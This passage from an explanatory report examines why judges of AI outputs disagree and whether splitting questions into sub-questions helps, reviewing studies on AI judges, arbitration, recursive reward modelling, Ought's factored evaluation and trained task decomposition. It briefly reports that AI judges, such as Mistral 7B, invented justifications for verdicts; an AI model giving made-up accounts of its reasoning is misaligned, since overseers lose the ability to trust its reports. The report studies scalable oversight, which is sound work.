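Part of the rise is automatic. If one annotator marks nothing in a sentence and the other marks a complication, they disagree at both levels, so removing that sentence must also remove a disagreement about elements. The analysis shows where people disagree, but it doesn't show that they would agree more if asked the two questions in turn. A major advantage is that it needs no new verdicts. If the hospital's judges recorded the type of fault along with each verdict, the hospital could check whether they disagree about whether there is a fault or about its type.

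Levi and colleagues also show that locating a dispute doesn't make it fixable. In a sentence that mentioned the hacking of the Democratic National Committee without describing it, one annotator saw a complication and the other saw nothing. A rule about passing references would settle such cases. Another sentence described a company's rebranding, which one annotator read as resolving a problem. No general rule would settle that dispute, because it depends on how a reader interprets one word in that sentence.

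Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced annotators into choices that the annotators might not have thought valid. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as expressing the relation "located in the capital". Anyone who rewrites a contested criterion should therefore check the new verdicts for accuracy as well as agreement.

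Decomposition helps with ambiguity when it separates the competing readings. The hospital could ask separately whether the summary is accurate enough for prescribing and whether it is accurate enough for a newsletter. A sub-question that asks whether the summary is "accurate enough" without saying for what will split the panel again.

### Different strictness

When one judge is stricter than the other, that judge gives the lower score in almost every dispute. Sunkavalli's essay markers, with their 219-point gap, were an example. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found an even more lopsided pattern while developing RaRE, a method that trains a language model on scores from a pair of AI judges. The method flagged 25.35% of 25,600 sampled answers as disputed, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.61% of those.

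Liu and colleagues examined two of these disputes. One answer concerned a child who refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek's model scored it 1.96. The other answer correctly identified a hormone as motilin but didn't name the motor complex that the rubric required. The models scored it 4.00 and 2.63.

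Liu and colleagues attribute both disputes to strictness because the criteria were explicit, but the two cases seem to need different responses. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly full marks to an answer that contradicted an essential criterion, which is hard to defend as mere leniency. The judges scored the whole rubric at once and gave no reasons, so GPT-4o-mini may have overlooked the criterion or noticed the violation and deducted little for it. Asking "Does the answer state that nobody should override the refusal?" would make either unlikely.

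In the motilin case, both judges might well agree that the answer names the right hormone and omits the motor complex, but they could still deduct different amounts. Sub-questions would produce agreement on the facts but would not resolve their dispute over the score, which needs a rule for partial credit.

If a judge is harsher by a steady amount, subtracting that judge's average offset is enough, without sub-questions or a rule.

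### Different weights and values

Two judges can make the same observations and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh those observations differently. Both may agree that a summary reports its figures correctly and leaves out one small trial, but one thinks the omission hardly matters and the other thinks it makes the summary unreliable. The clearest sign of this cause is that the judges agree on every sub-question but disagree on the overall verdict.

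Even professional rubric writers don't share a common set of weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average rank correlation was 0.195, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, so those rubrics tended to give more credit for criteria the panel rated less necessary.

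Decomposition is a good way to detect that overseers disagree because they weigh the parts of a question differently, but it can't resolve that disagreement. Even when they agree on every part, the rule for recombining the answers sets how much each part counts, so whoever wrote the rule has settled the dispute. It is better to agree on the weights openly before the overseers see the item, or to report the verdict that each set of weights would give.

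Judges with different values may disagree because they want different outcomes. One doctor may prefer a summary that stresses every possible harm, so that patients can choose for themselves, while another may prefer one that encourages patients to take a useful drug. Their disagreement should persist after reruns, shared evidence and agreement on the sub-questions. A rubric can force a verdict, as it did on the child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the judges are then applying the rubric author's values. Someone with the authority to choose between the values has to decide, and until then the panel should record the disagreement.

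### Questions too large to hold in mind

Judges may also disagree because a question requires them to keep track of too much at once. A judge who reads twelve trials may notice a wrong dosage in the third and forget to check the side effects in the ninth. In such cases, judges should point to different faults and readily accept the ones others found once they see them. Decomposition suits this kind of dispute best, because each sub-question requires only one manageable check and no one has to change their standards.

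There is little direct evidence on how often overload causes disputes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians did not disagree significantly more about longer responses. But the physicians checked each response against one criterion at a time, which would have prevented much of the overload.

### What divides physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of AI responses to health questions. In each judgment, one of 186 physicians had marked whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of response and criterion.

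That figure is a reason to expect less from decomposition. The physicians disagreed on more than one case in five even though each was answering a narrow question. The cases also used just 34 criteria, which physicians had agreed on in advance.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the met-or-not-met verdicts among its sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
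| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict. The square root of 0.0043 is 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate differed from the average by around 7 percentage points. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two physicians' verdicts on the same case averages about 0.22, which is the disagreement rate. Differences in strictness account for 2 × 0.0043 = 0.0086 of that, or about 4%. The RaRE judges were very different in this respect, so correcting for strictness may help a panel of AI models a lot but a panel of doctors only a little.

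Criteria mattered more for whether a response passed than for whether physicians disagreed about it. Differences between criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the model, so rewriting the worst few criteria would have removed only a small part of the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judged particular cases. That seems too strong. Their model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised. Based on the disagreement rate, a little over 70% of the remainder appears to be real disagreement.

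The most useful result concerns uncertainty in the user's question. Other physicians had sorted the questions by consensus into those with uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and those with only uncertainty that medicine cannot currently resolve.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
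| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty, where information is missing, multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Irreducible uncertainty, where medicine doesn't know the answer, had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). Perhaps physicians easily agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know, but each fills in missing information differently.

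Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and conclude that most disagreement would remain after better prompt design. But if supplying missing information lowered the disagreement rate for reducible uncertainty from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 506 of the roughly 1,636 disputes in the three groups would disappear, or 31%. This assumes that missing information causes the extra disputes and that someone can supply it, neither of which the study tested. Still, the case for trying to add context before decomposing is stronger than one would expect from the 3% figure.

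The study can't separate slips from stable differences of opinion, because no physician judged the same case twice. Slips could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with ambiguous cell changes agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Most disputes in the HealthBench cases were also ties, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two judges.

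Nothing they measured predicted individual disputes well either. A model using features such as length and wording scored an AUROC of 0.58, and one using a numerical representation of the text's meaning scored 0.485, no better than guessing. A hospital in this position would have to collect several verdicts on each case to find out which ones its judges disagree on.

### Arbitration

Arbitration takes one judgment per dispute, so for the price of a single breakdown the hospital could arbitrate 18 disputes.

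*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested arbitration on short factual answers. A later version of the paper calls the method CLEV. Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, decided whether each answer matched a reference answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted only when they disagreed. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, arbitration raised kappa with the majority of three human annotators from 0.467 to 0.773 and macro F1 from 72.9% to 86.6%. Macro F1 averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

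Arbitration gives the same final verdicts as a majority vote of all three models, because a third vote can't change the result when the other two agree. It therefore uses fewer judgments than that vote but is no more accurate. On TriviaQA, where the primary judges disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers, arbitration takes an average of at most 2.2 judgments per answer instead of 3. On FreshQA, which asks about recent events, disagreement reached 44.3% and the average rises to about 2.4.

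The conditions also suited arbitration. The judges are now old and made many mistakes that another model could correct, and the reference answer supplied the knowledge they needed. For example, Mistral 7B rejected the answer "Hermann Müller" even though it matched the reference answer, and invented a historical reason. A second opinion works well for such errors. But in a dispute over standards or values, the arbitrator only adds another set of standards, and the choice of arbitrator can decide the verdict.

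### Discarding disputed samples or criteria

When judges' scores serve as training data, developers can throw away the disputed ones. RaRE measures disagreement as the range of the scores divided by the largest possible range:

d = (highest score − lowest score) / (L − 1)

L is the top of a scale that starts at 1. With a threshold of 0.30 on a five-point scale, scores more than 1.2 points apart count as a dispute. The bone-marrow answer has a d of 0.76 and the motilin answer 0.34, so both exceed the threshold.

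The model in training writes eight answers to each question and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. RaRE replaces a disputed answer's score with the average score of the undisputed answers, so the model learns nothing from the disputed answer.

Liu and colleagues compared the resulting models on HealthBench. Training on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores without a filter gave 0.307. Filtering out about 5% of the answers raised this to 0.347, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Using the filter with a different pair of judges, weighted by their confidence, gave a score of 0.364.

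The gain from 0.339 to 0.347 is not solid evidence on its own. The 95% intervals overlap, and they reflect the choice of test questions, not luck in training. The results were also erratic when Liu and colleagues varied the threshold and tested on 1,000 questions:

| Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% did harm while dropping 5% helped, which is hard to explain unless training runs vary considerably by chance. On a science benchmark, where Liu and colleagues trained each model five times, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant. The 0.364 result is more convincing because its interval lies entirely above the interval for each single judge, and because a second model also ranked it first after regrading the answers.

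Discarding answers makes sense in training because there are always more samples, but an overseer who must decide whether to approve a particular summary can't discard it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. They tried reusing the discarded answers later in training and gained nothing, but they did not rejudge them one criterion at a time. The bone-marrow case suggests that rejudging them this way would be worth trying.

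CalibratedRubric discards criteria instead of answers. Chen and colleagues estimate how reliably judges can apply a criterion as

(1 + number of outputs with unanimous verdicts) / (2 + number of outputs judged)

and keep it if the result is at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 13 of 15 outputs scores 14/17, or 0.82, and stays. With 12 it scores 0.76 and goes. This tolerates occasional slips, unlike a rule that demands unanimity every time. The method needs at least three judges to be informative.

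On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised kappa between the AI judges and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. But it can remove many criteria, and in one set of financial tasks only 286 of 624 remained. Part of the higher agreement comes from removing the hard questions from the test, and a criterion that often splits judges may be the one that matters most. On the legal tasks, the AI judges' agreement with each other on a criterion correlated only weakly (0.127) with their agreement with people. The AI judges also said "yes" 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people, and a filter based on disagreement can't correct leniency that all the judges share.

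### Discussion and recording the split

Discussion suits disputes in which one judge has noticed something that would persuade the others. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied which disputes discussion can settle, using 316 crowd workers. Some workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and others judged whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the case in writing over two rounds, and then its members voted again privately. Workers could also vote that the case was irresolvable. After dropouts, 308 groups remained, about a third of them with two members.

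Workers chose the causes of each dispute from a list of six. Before the discussion, 49% of those on the lived-or-died task expected missing context to cause disagreement, compared with 4% on the sarcasm task. For contradictory evidence, the figures were 18% and 43%. The mix of causes depends heavily on the task, so a hospital can't assume that its judges disagree for the same reasons as judges elsewhere.

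Three causes made agreement less likely: subjectivity, vague definitions and contradictory evidence. When every member of a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about 88% lower than when none did. The odds were about 77% lower for vague definitions and for contradictory evidence each. The best-fitting model did not include the other three causes, which were missing context, overlooked details and a need for expertise. However, workers described some successes in those terms, such as pointing out words in the sentence that others had overlooked.

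The direction of causation is uncertain, however, because the model used the reasons that workers gave after the discussion, and a group might have called a case subjective because it had failed to agree. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Groups were less likely to agree when their members contributed equally, so in some of the groups that agreed, a talkative member may have worn the others down.

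Recording the split takes no further judgments. The hospital could report that two judges approved the summary and that the third considers it too confident for prescribing decisions. This preserves a warning that a majority vote would discard, and it is the honest response when judges differ in values. But it leaves the reader to resolve the disagreement, so it is a poor response to a slip that one more look would correct.

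### Choosing a response

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) comes closest to testing whether matching the response to the cause helps. Its workflow measures how much of the uncertainty in the first round of judging comes from ambiguity within each person's judgment and how much comes from disagreement between people. It then adds context or arranges a discussion, depending on which should reduce the uncertainty more.

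The study tried this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. These results are encouraging for diagnosis, but they measure uncertainty rather than accuracy, and the study did not include decomposition among its responses.

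Diagnosing why overseers disagree can take more judgments than it saves. Suppose the hospital has 20 disputed summaries. Five involve slips, five involve missing facts, four involve differences in strictness and six involve questions that are too large. Breaking down all 20 takes 360 judgments. If each slip takes one judgment, each missing fact three, each difference in strictness none and each large question 18, the total is only 128. But if the hospital first runs each judge four more times on every disputed summary to find the slips, that adds 240 judgments and brings the total to 368, more than breaking down every summary.

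It therefore makes sense to start with the verdicts already on file, which can reveal a harsh judge or a troublesome criterion at no extra cost. Next, the hospital can ask each judge to point to the passage that led to their verdict, and show those passages to the other judges. Reruns are best saved for disagreements that remain unexplained, unless the judges are cheap models.

An AI judge's explanation of its verdict may be unreliable, since Badshah and Sajjad found that judges often invented justifications. A better way to find the cause of a disagreement is to give the judge a particular fact and see whether its verdict changes. A dispute may also have several causes at once, so the responses below are starting points.

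| Cause | Test | First response | Can decomposition help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The verdict changes when the judge looks again | Rerun or arbitration | Yes, but it costs more |
| Missing knowledge | The verdict changes when the judge gets the fact | Supply the fact and ask again | Only to find out what is missing |
| Ambiguous question or criterion | The same wording splits the panel on many items | Clarify the wording or add context | Yes, if it separates the readings |
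| Different strictness | One judge is nearly always harsher | Correct the offset or set a rule for partial credit | Only if a judge is ignoring an explicit criterion |
| Different weights | Judges agree on the parts but not on the whole | Agree on weights, or report the result under each set | It reveals the cause but doesn't settle it |
| Different values | The split survives shared facts and discussion | Record the split and refer the choice to someone with authority | No |
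| Question too large | Judges find different faults and accept each other's | Decomposition | Yes |

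## Breaking a disputed question into sub-questions

Once a hospital has dealt with disputes caused by slips, missing facts and harsh judges, breaking the remaining disputed questions into sub-questions may help. But poorly written sub-questions can leave the judges as divided as before or miss the fault that divided them.

### Five ways to split a question

The hospital could split its question about the blood-pressure summary in five ways.

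| Split by | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or sentence | The text, cut into pieces | The original question, asked about each piece | "Is the paragraph on side effects accurate?" |
| Factual claim | The text, rewritten as separate claims | A verdict on whether the sources support each claim | "Did the fourth trial last two years?" |
| Rubric criterion | The whole text and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | "Does the summary mention serious side effects?" |
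| Step of an argument | Some premises and the conclusion drawn from them | A verdict on whether the conclusion follows | "Do these trials show a benefit for older patients in particular?" |
| Crux | The judges' reasons for opposing verdicts | The premise on which those reasons conflict | "Would the conclusion survive if the summary included the missing trial?" |

Splitting a text by passage is the easiest method to automate, because a program can cut the text every few hundred words without understanding it. This method can catch faults within one passage but misses faults that span passages, such as a conclusion on page three that doesn't account for a warning on page one.

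Splitting by claim requires someone to rewrite the text as a list, and the list can leave things out. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators were given lists of claims extracted from short passages. They rated whether each claim could be inferred from its passage and counted the claims missing from each list. Their ratings correlated at 0.74 but their counts at only 0.58, so omissions were harder to agree on than errors. People who check claim by claim can also still disagree about how much detail is enough. When human and AI majorities disagreed in *LongRecall* (2025), the cause was often a difference of interpretation, such as whether secondary details needed support.

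Scoring each criterion separately helps show where judges disagree. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) had two AI judges score arguments on seven dimensions. They agreed on whether to give a failing score in 99.1% of 72,587 cases, though this may mostly be because failing scores were rare. Their disagreements were concentrated in the evidence an argument rests on (its "grounds"), where they differed on 2.0% to 3.7% of scores, compared with at most 0.1% on relevance. A hospital with a similar record of disagreements would know to ask about the evidence.

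Mathematical proofs already come in steps, so they suit step-by-step judging. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), an AI judge that read whole proofs agreed poorly with people on 80 labelled examples. Five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for the steps, reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no false acceptances and no false rejections. Summaries of medical studies rarely have steps that are so easy to separate.

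A crux is harder to find because it depends on how the judges reasoned and may not appear in the text. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had language models forecast the same events several times. They defined a crux as a sub-question on which the forecasts differed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. In one method, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance. In another, they compared finished forecasts two at a time and asked for a specific factual premise on which the pair differed, worded as a neutral yes-or-no question.

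The model was poor at guessing in advance where the forecasts would differ. Before a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it asked whether free throws would be decisive, but one thing the forecasts actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Although the model had read every scouting report behind the forecasts, its guesses matched the real cruxes less often than a random shuffle would have. Reading one finished forecast helped, but the model still missed many cruxes.

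Comparing forecasts in pairs revealed far more cruxes. Nine forecasts of a game form 36 pairs, which yielded a median of 28 distinct cruxes. Five forecasts form only 10 pairs, but comparing them revealed 61% of the cruxes found with all nine. A panel of three has just three pairs, so comparing them takes little work but may miss some cruxes. Reber and colleagues also compare forecasts that reach the same conclusion, since these can rest on conflicting premises. The hospital should likewise compare its two approving judges with each other. These results may not apply to overseers with different backgrounds, because the study compared runs of AI forecasters. Also, a premise that might change a conclusion won't always do so.

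Having each judge list the evidence on both sides and then answer the whole question again may be simpler than using sub-questions, but in one test it corrected only about half of the mistaken verdicts at best. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried this with four AI judges that had called claims supported or refuted when the evidence conflicted. Listing the evidence first corrected 24 of 44, 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 of those verdicts. In one comparison, the judge became more likely to report a conflict but no better at recognising one. Listing the evidence removed 17 overconfident verdicts but added 11 mistaken verdicts of "conflicting".

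### Fixed lists and questions written for the dispute

The hospital could use the same sub-questions for every disputed summary or write new ones each time. A fixed list takes no extra work per dispute and lets the hospital compare results across summaries. It also stops anyone from wording the questions to favour one side. But whoever writes the list has to guess what future judges will disagree about, and the basketball forecasts suggest that such guesses can be badly wrong.

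Some evidence favours criteria written for the specific case. *Thomson* (2026) describes DeCE, which derives its criteria from each question's reference answer. It checks whether the reference supports the answer's claims and whether the answer covers what the reference requires. An ordinary AI judge's scores correlated with expert judgement at only about 0.35, and DeCE closed most of the gap. But DeCE needs a reference answer, which overseers of new work usually don't have.

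In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves and score the results. Agents trained with a fresh rubric for each part succeeded on 72.26% of tasks, compared with 67.77% for agents that reused a single rubric. Neither this study nor the one on DeCE involved writing criteria in response to a disagreement, so they support doing so only indirectly.

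Someone who writes questions for a particular dispute has seen the votes, and may word the questions so that the majority wins. A fixed list avoids this risk. Lyu and colleagues guard against a similar problem by making an agent commit to its criteria before work on the sub-task begins. The hospital can't write its questions before the dispute, but it can fix their wording and the rule for combining the answers before any judge answers them. It could also use a short fixed list for what every summary must do, and add one or two questions based on the judges' reasons.

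### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which help from one AI agent makes it possible to train the next.

1. A user rates the results of agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and A₁ learns by trial and error to score well on it.
2. The user moves on to a harder task for a new agent, A₂, and splits the evaluation of A₂'s work into simpler jobs.
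3. A₁ does those jobs, for example by summarising material or checking part of the result.
4. The user combines this help into a rating, which trains the reward model for A₂.
5. A₂ then helps the user evaluate A₃. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps with the evaluation of agent Aₖ.

If A₂ writes research papers, for instance, A₁ might check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

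The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that it holds again once the user asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This matters for panels because their verdicts are often yes or no. The hospital can't check the dissenter's "no" without repeating the review, but it can check "no, because the summary covers only eleven trials" by counting the trials.

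The decomposition must also be exhaustive. If the user neglects one aspect of the work, training may push the new agent in an undesirable direction on that aspect. As one remedy, they suggest having one agent propose a decomposition and another point out what it omits. They leave open whether a simpler agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

The original scheme decomposes by task. The user gets help because an evaluation is too hard, and there is no panel whose disagreement could trigger a split. Experiments in this tradition therefore provide evidence about writing and answering sub-questions, but not about using disagreement to choose which questions to split.

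### Ought's trials with human judges

Researchers first studied some of these ideas with people in place of AI. In *What we do and why* (2019), the non-profit research organisation Ought describes trials of what it called factored evaluation. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong answer.

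The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Each question went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a malicious expert and could ask further questions. The experts could not lie about what the text said, so judges could rely on quotations from it.

Ought did not manage to show that the method worked reliably. Participants struggled to come up with good questions, and the trees of questions grew very large. If every judge asks six questions, three levels contain 258 questions (6 + 36 + 216). One real tree reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and it was still unfinished after more than two months. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore.

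Ought also pointed researchers to a machine-learning project on deciding when a quick answer is good enough and when to break the question down. This resembles a trigger for decomposition, but the decision was about how much computing effort an AI system should use, not about disagreement among judges.

The next experiment gave judges a ready-made decomposition. Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews, and the experts had to be at least 90% sure whether each claim was true. The expert then built a small argument for each claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

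Ought collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four people on each step. The table shows how the method performed at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 the argument had a layer of sub-claims.

| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
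| 1 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting everything would have scored 0.51, so the evidence helped somewhat. The difference in accuracy between depth 1 and depth 2 is too small to show that sub-claims helped. Ought also chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, and three other settings for depth 2 gave accuracies of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67.

The judges disagreed widely even about single steps, which is discouraging for the loop. At depth 2, the best setting was close to a rule of rejecting a step if any judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being valid. This is only weak evidence that a lone dissenter can be worth hearing, because Ought picked the rule afterwards.

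To study the errors, Ought used a different cutoff, at which the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Eight of the nine also involved steps that were too complex. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". It was clear from the rest of the review that they were immature adults, but no short quotation conveyed this, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of noticing the error.

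Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

### Books, critiques and programs

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used decomposition to summarise novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, with AI models doing most of the subtasks. A program cut each novel into pieces. A model summarised each piece, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They worked only from the text the model had summarised at that step, which might itself be a set of summaries. Without the decomposition, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much, because someone would have had to read the whole book.

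For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below the average for human-written summaries. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries of any of the individual parts, because errors at each level carried over to the next. Someone who checks only one step can therefore approve a summary that accurately reflects the summaries it was based on but is wrong about the book.

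Cutting the text in a fixed way also caused problems. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given too little of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. Moving the boundaries between pieces also changed the summaries considerably. If a hospital splits reports at arbitrary points, its verdicts could likewise change depending on where the splits fall.

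In a later OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to list everything wrong with a summary (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by a model. A critique turns "Is this summary good?" into a narrower question, such as "Does it wrongly describe a video game as a medieval kingdom?"

People with this help found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw in it, people found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. These writers judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without, so the increase did not come only from invalid critiques.

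The model's critiques still left out useful objections. The model was better at recognising poor summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. A panel that takes all its sub-questions from a model's critiques could therefore miss faults that the model can detect. The experiment also measured how many faults people found, not how often they reached the right verdict.

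The strongest result for decomposition as help for people comes from programming. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 reorganise faulty programs into smaller functions, each with a clear job. They measured how useful a decomposition was by the quality of the program while someone repaired it:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

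Here eval(Aₜ) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair. Suppose a program passes half its tests for 30 minutes and all of them for the next 30. Its score is 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 45. If a better decomposition lets the programmer fix it after 10 minutes, the score rises to 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 55.

GPT-4 learned from five pairs of more and less helpful decompositions, along with programmers' comments on them. In a study with 30 programmers and 177 hours of work, the decompositions raised the share of fully repaired programs from 30.0% to 63.3% for non-experts and from 56.7% to 90% for experts. They helped mainly on hard problems and made little difference on those that took non-experts less than 25 minutes. This supports decomposing selectively, though Wen and colleagues identified the hard problems by repair time, not by disagreement.

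When people compared two decompositions without repairing the program, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 did so 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. A mechanical rule that moved every loop and condition into its own function didn't help GPT-4 much. On one benchmark, 16.7% of programs were correct after GPT-4 repaired them using this rule, compared with 18.3% without decomposition and 21.7% with the learned method.

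Anyone who designs sub-questions should therefore test whether they help judges, even when the sub-questions look sensible. Wen and colleagues could do this more easily because programs come with tests. They did not study the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which overseers most need help with.

### Training models to decompose

Recent work trains AI models to choose how to split a task. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a project with a 2025 position paper, proposes rewarding a model when its way of splitting a task leads to a correct final answer. Each part must also be simple enough for a weaker model to carry out and for a person or human-level model to judge. The project leaves open whether good parts guarantee a good final answer.

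Lyu and colleagues went further and trained a single model to split tasks, carry out the parts and judge the results. Before handing over a sub-task, the agent writes a few criteria with weights that add up to 1. It then scores the result:

s = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Each c is the score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. The gate g is 1 if the copy completed the sub-task and 0 if it did not. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 1 and 0.5, a completed sub-task gets 0.8.

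The model also has to learn to write rubrics that separate good work from bad. It attempts the same sub-task several times, and an outside check labels each attempt a success or a failure. Training penalises a rubric unless it scores every success above every failure by a set margin. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and a success scores 0.8 while a failure scores 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. A separate reward encourages useful splits by crediting each handover with the share of the finished work that it organised.

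The full method succeeded on 74.31% of tasks in a crafting game and 65.07% in a text game that required coordination. A similar agent trained with simple pass-or-fail scores did 5.38 and 13.14 percentage points worse, respectively. Using rubrics without training the model to write them gave a smaller gain in the crafting game and a slightly lower success rate in the text game. Training the model to write good criteria therefore mattered more than using criteria alone.

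Lyu and colleagues also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading the scores of different attempts further apart. Average success fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. A rubric that ranks every attempt backwards spreads the scores just as widely, so spread is not evidence that the ranking is right. Similarly, a sub-question can sharply divide a panel of judges and still be irrelevant.

The results come from one small model and two artificial games, and outside checks supplied the training labels. Few of the fuzzy questions that divide overseers have reliable labels of this kind. The study measured whether agents finished their tasks, so it can't show whether sub-questions written by a trained model would settle disputes among judges.

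### The procedure and when to stop

The pseudocode below covers the part of the loop that follows a disputed vote. All rounds share one budget.

```
SPLIT(question):        # the panel disagrees on this question
    ask each judge for a reason and the passage behind it
    if the judges accept the same facts but differ in values:
        return UNDECIDED, with each position

    parts = questions written from the judges' reasons
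    in the first round, add the fixed checks
    ask someone else what the parts leave out
    fix the wording and the recombination rule
    if the budget cannot cover every judge on every part:
        return UNDECIDED, with the reasons so far

    have each judge answer every part alone
    for each part that still divides the panel:
        if the same evidence would settle it and the question above it:
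            mark it UNDECIDED        # the split narrowed nothing
        else:
            answer = SPLIT(part)
    return RECOMBINE(all answers)
```

Splitting stops when the judges agree on every part, and the recombination rule then produces a verdict. But the parts may still leave out something that matters. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), AI judges that agreed on the measured attributes of two answers still sometimes disagreed about which answer was better, even with an inventory of 87 attributes. A simple safeguard is to show the judges their agreed answers and ask them the whole question again. If they still disagree, either the parts omit something or the judges weigh them differently.

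The budget rule applies before each round, because a half-finished round can leave the panel with answers it can't combine. Ought's unfinished tree shows why a limit is necessary.

The panel also needs a way to tell whether splitting a question has narrowed the dispute. Reber and colleagues treat two cruxes as the same if the same evidence would confirm or refute both, and the hospital can use this test. "Is the summary trustworthy?" and "Is it accurate enough to rely on?" require the same evidence, so one only rewords the other. A question about one trial requires much less evidence, so it does narrow the dispute.

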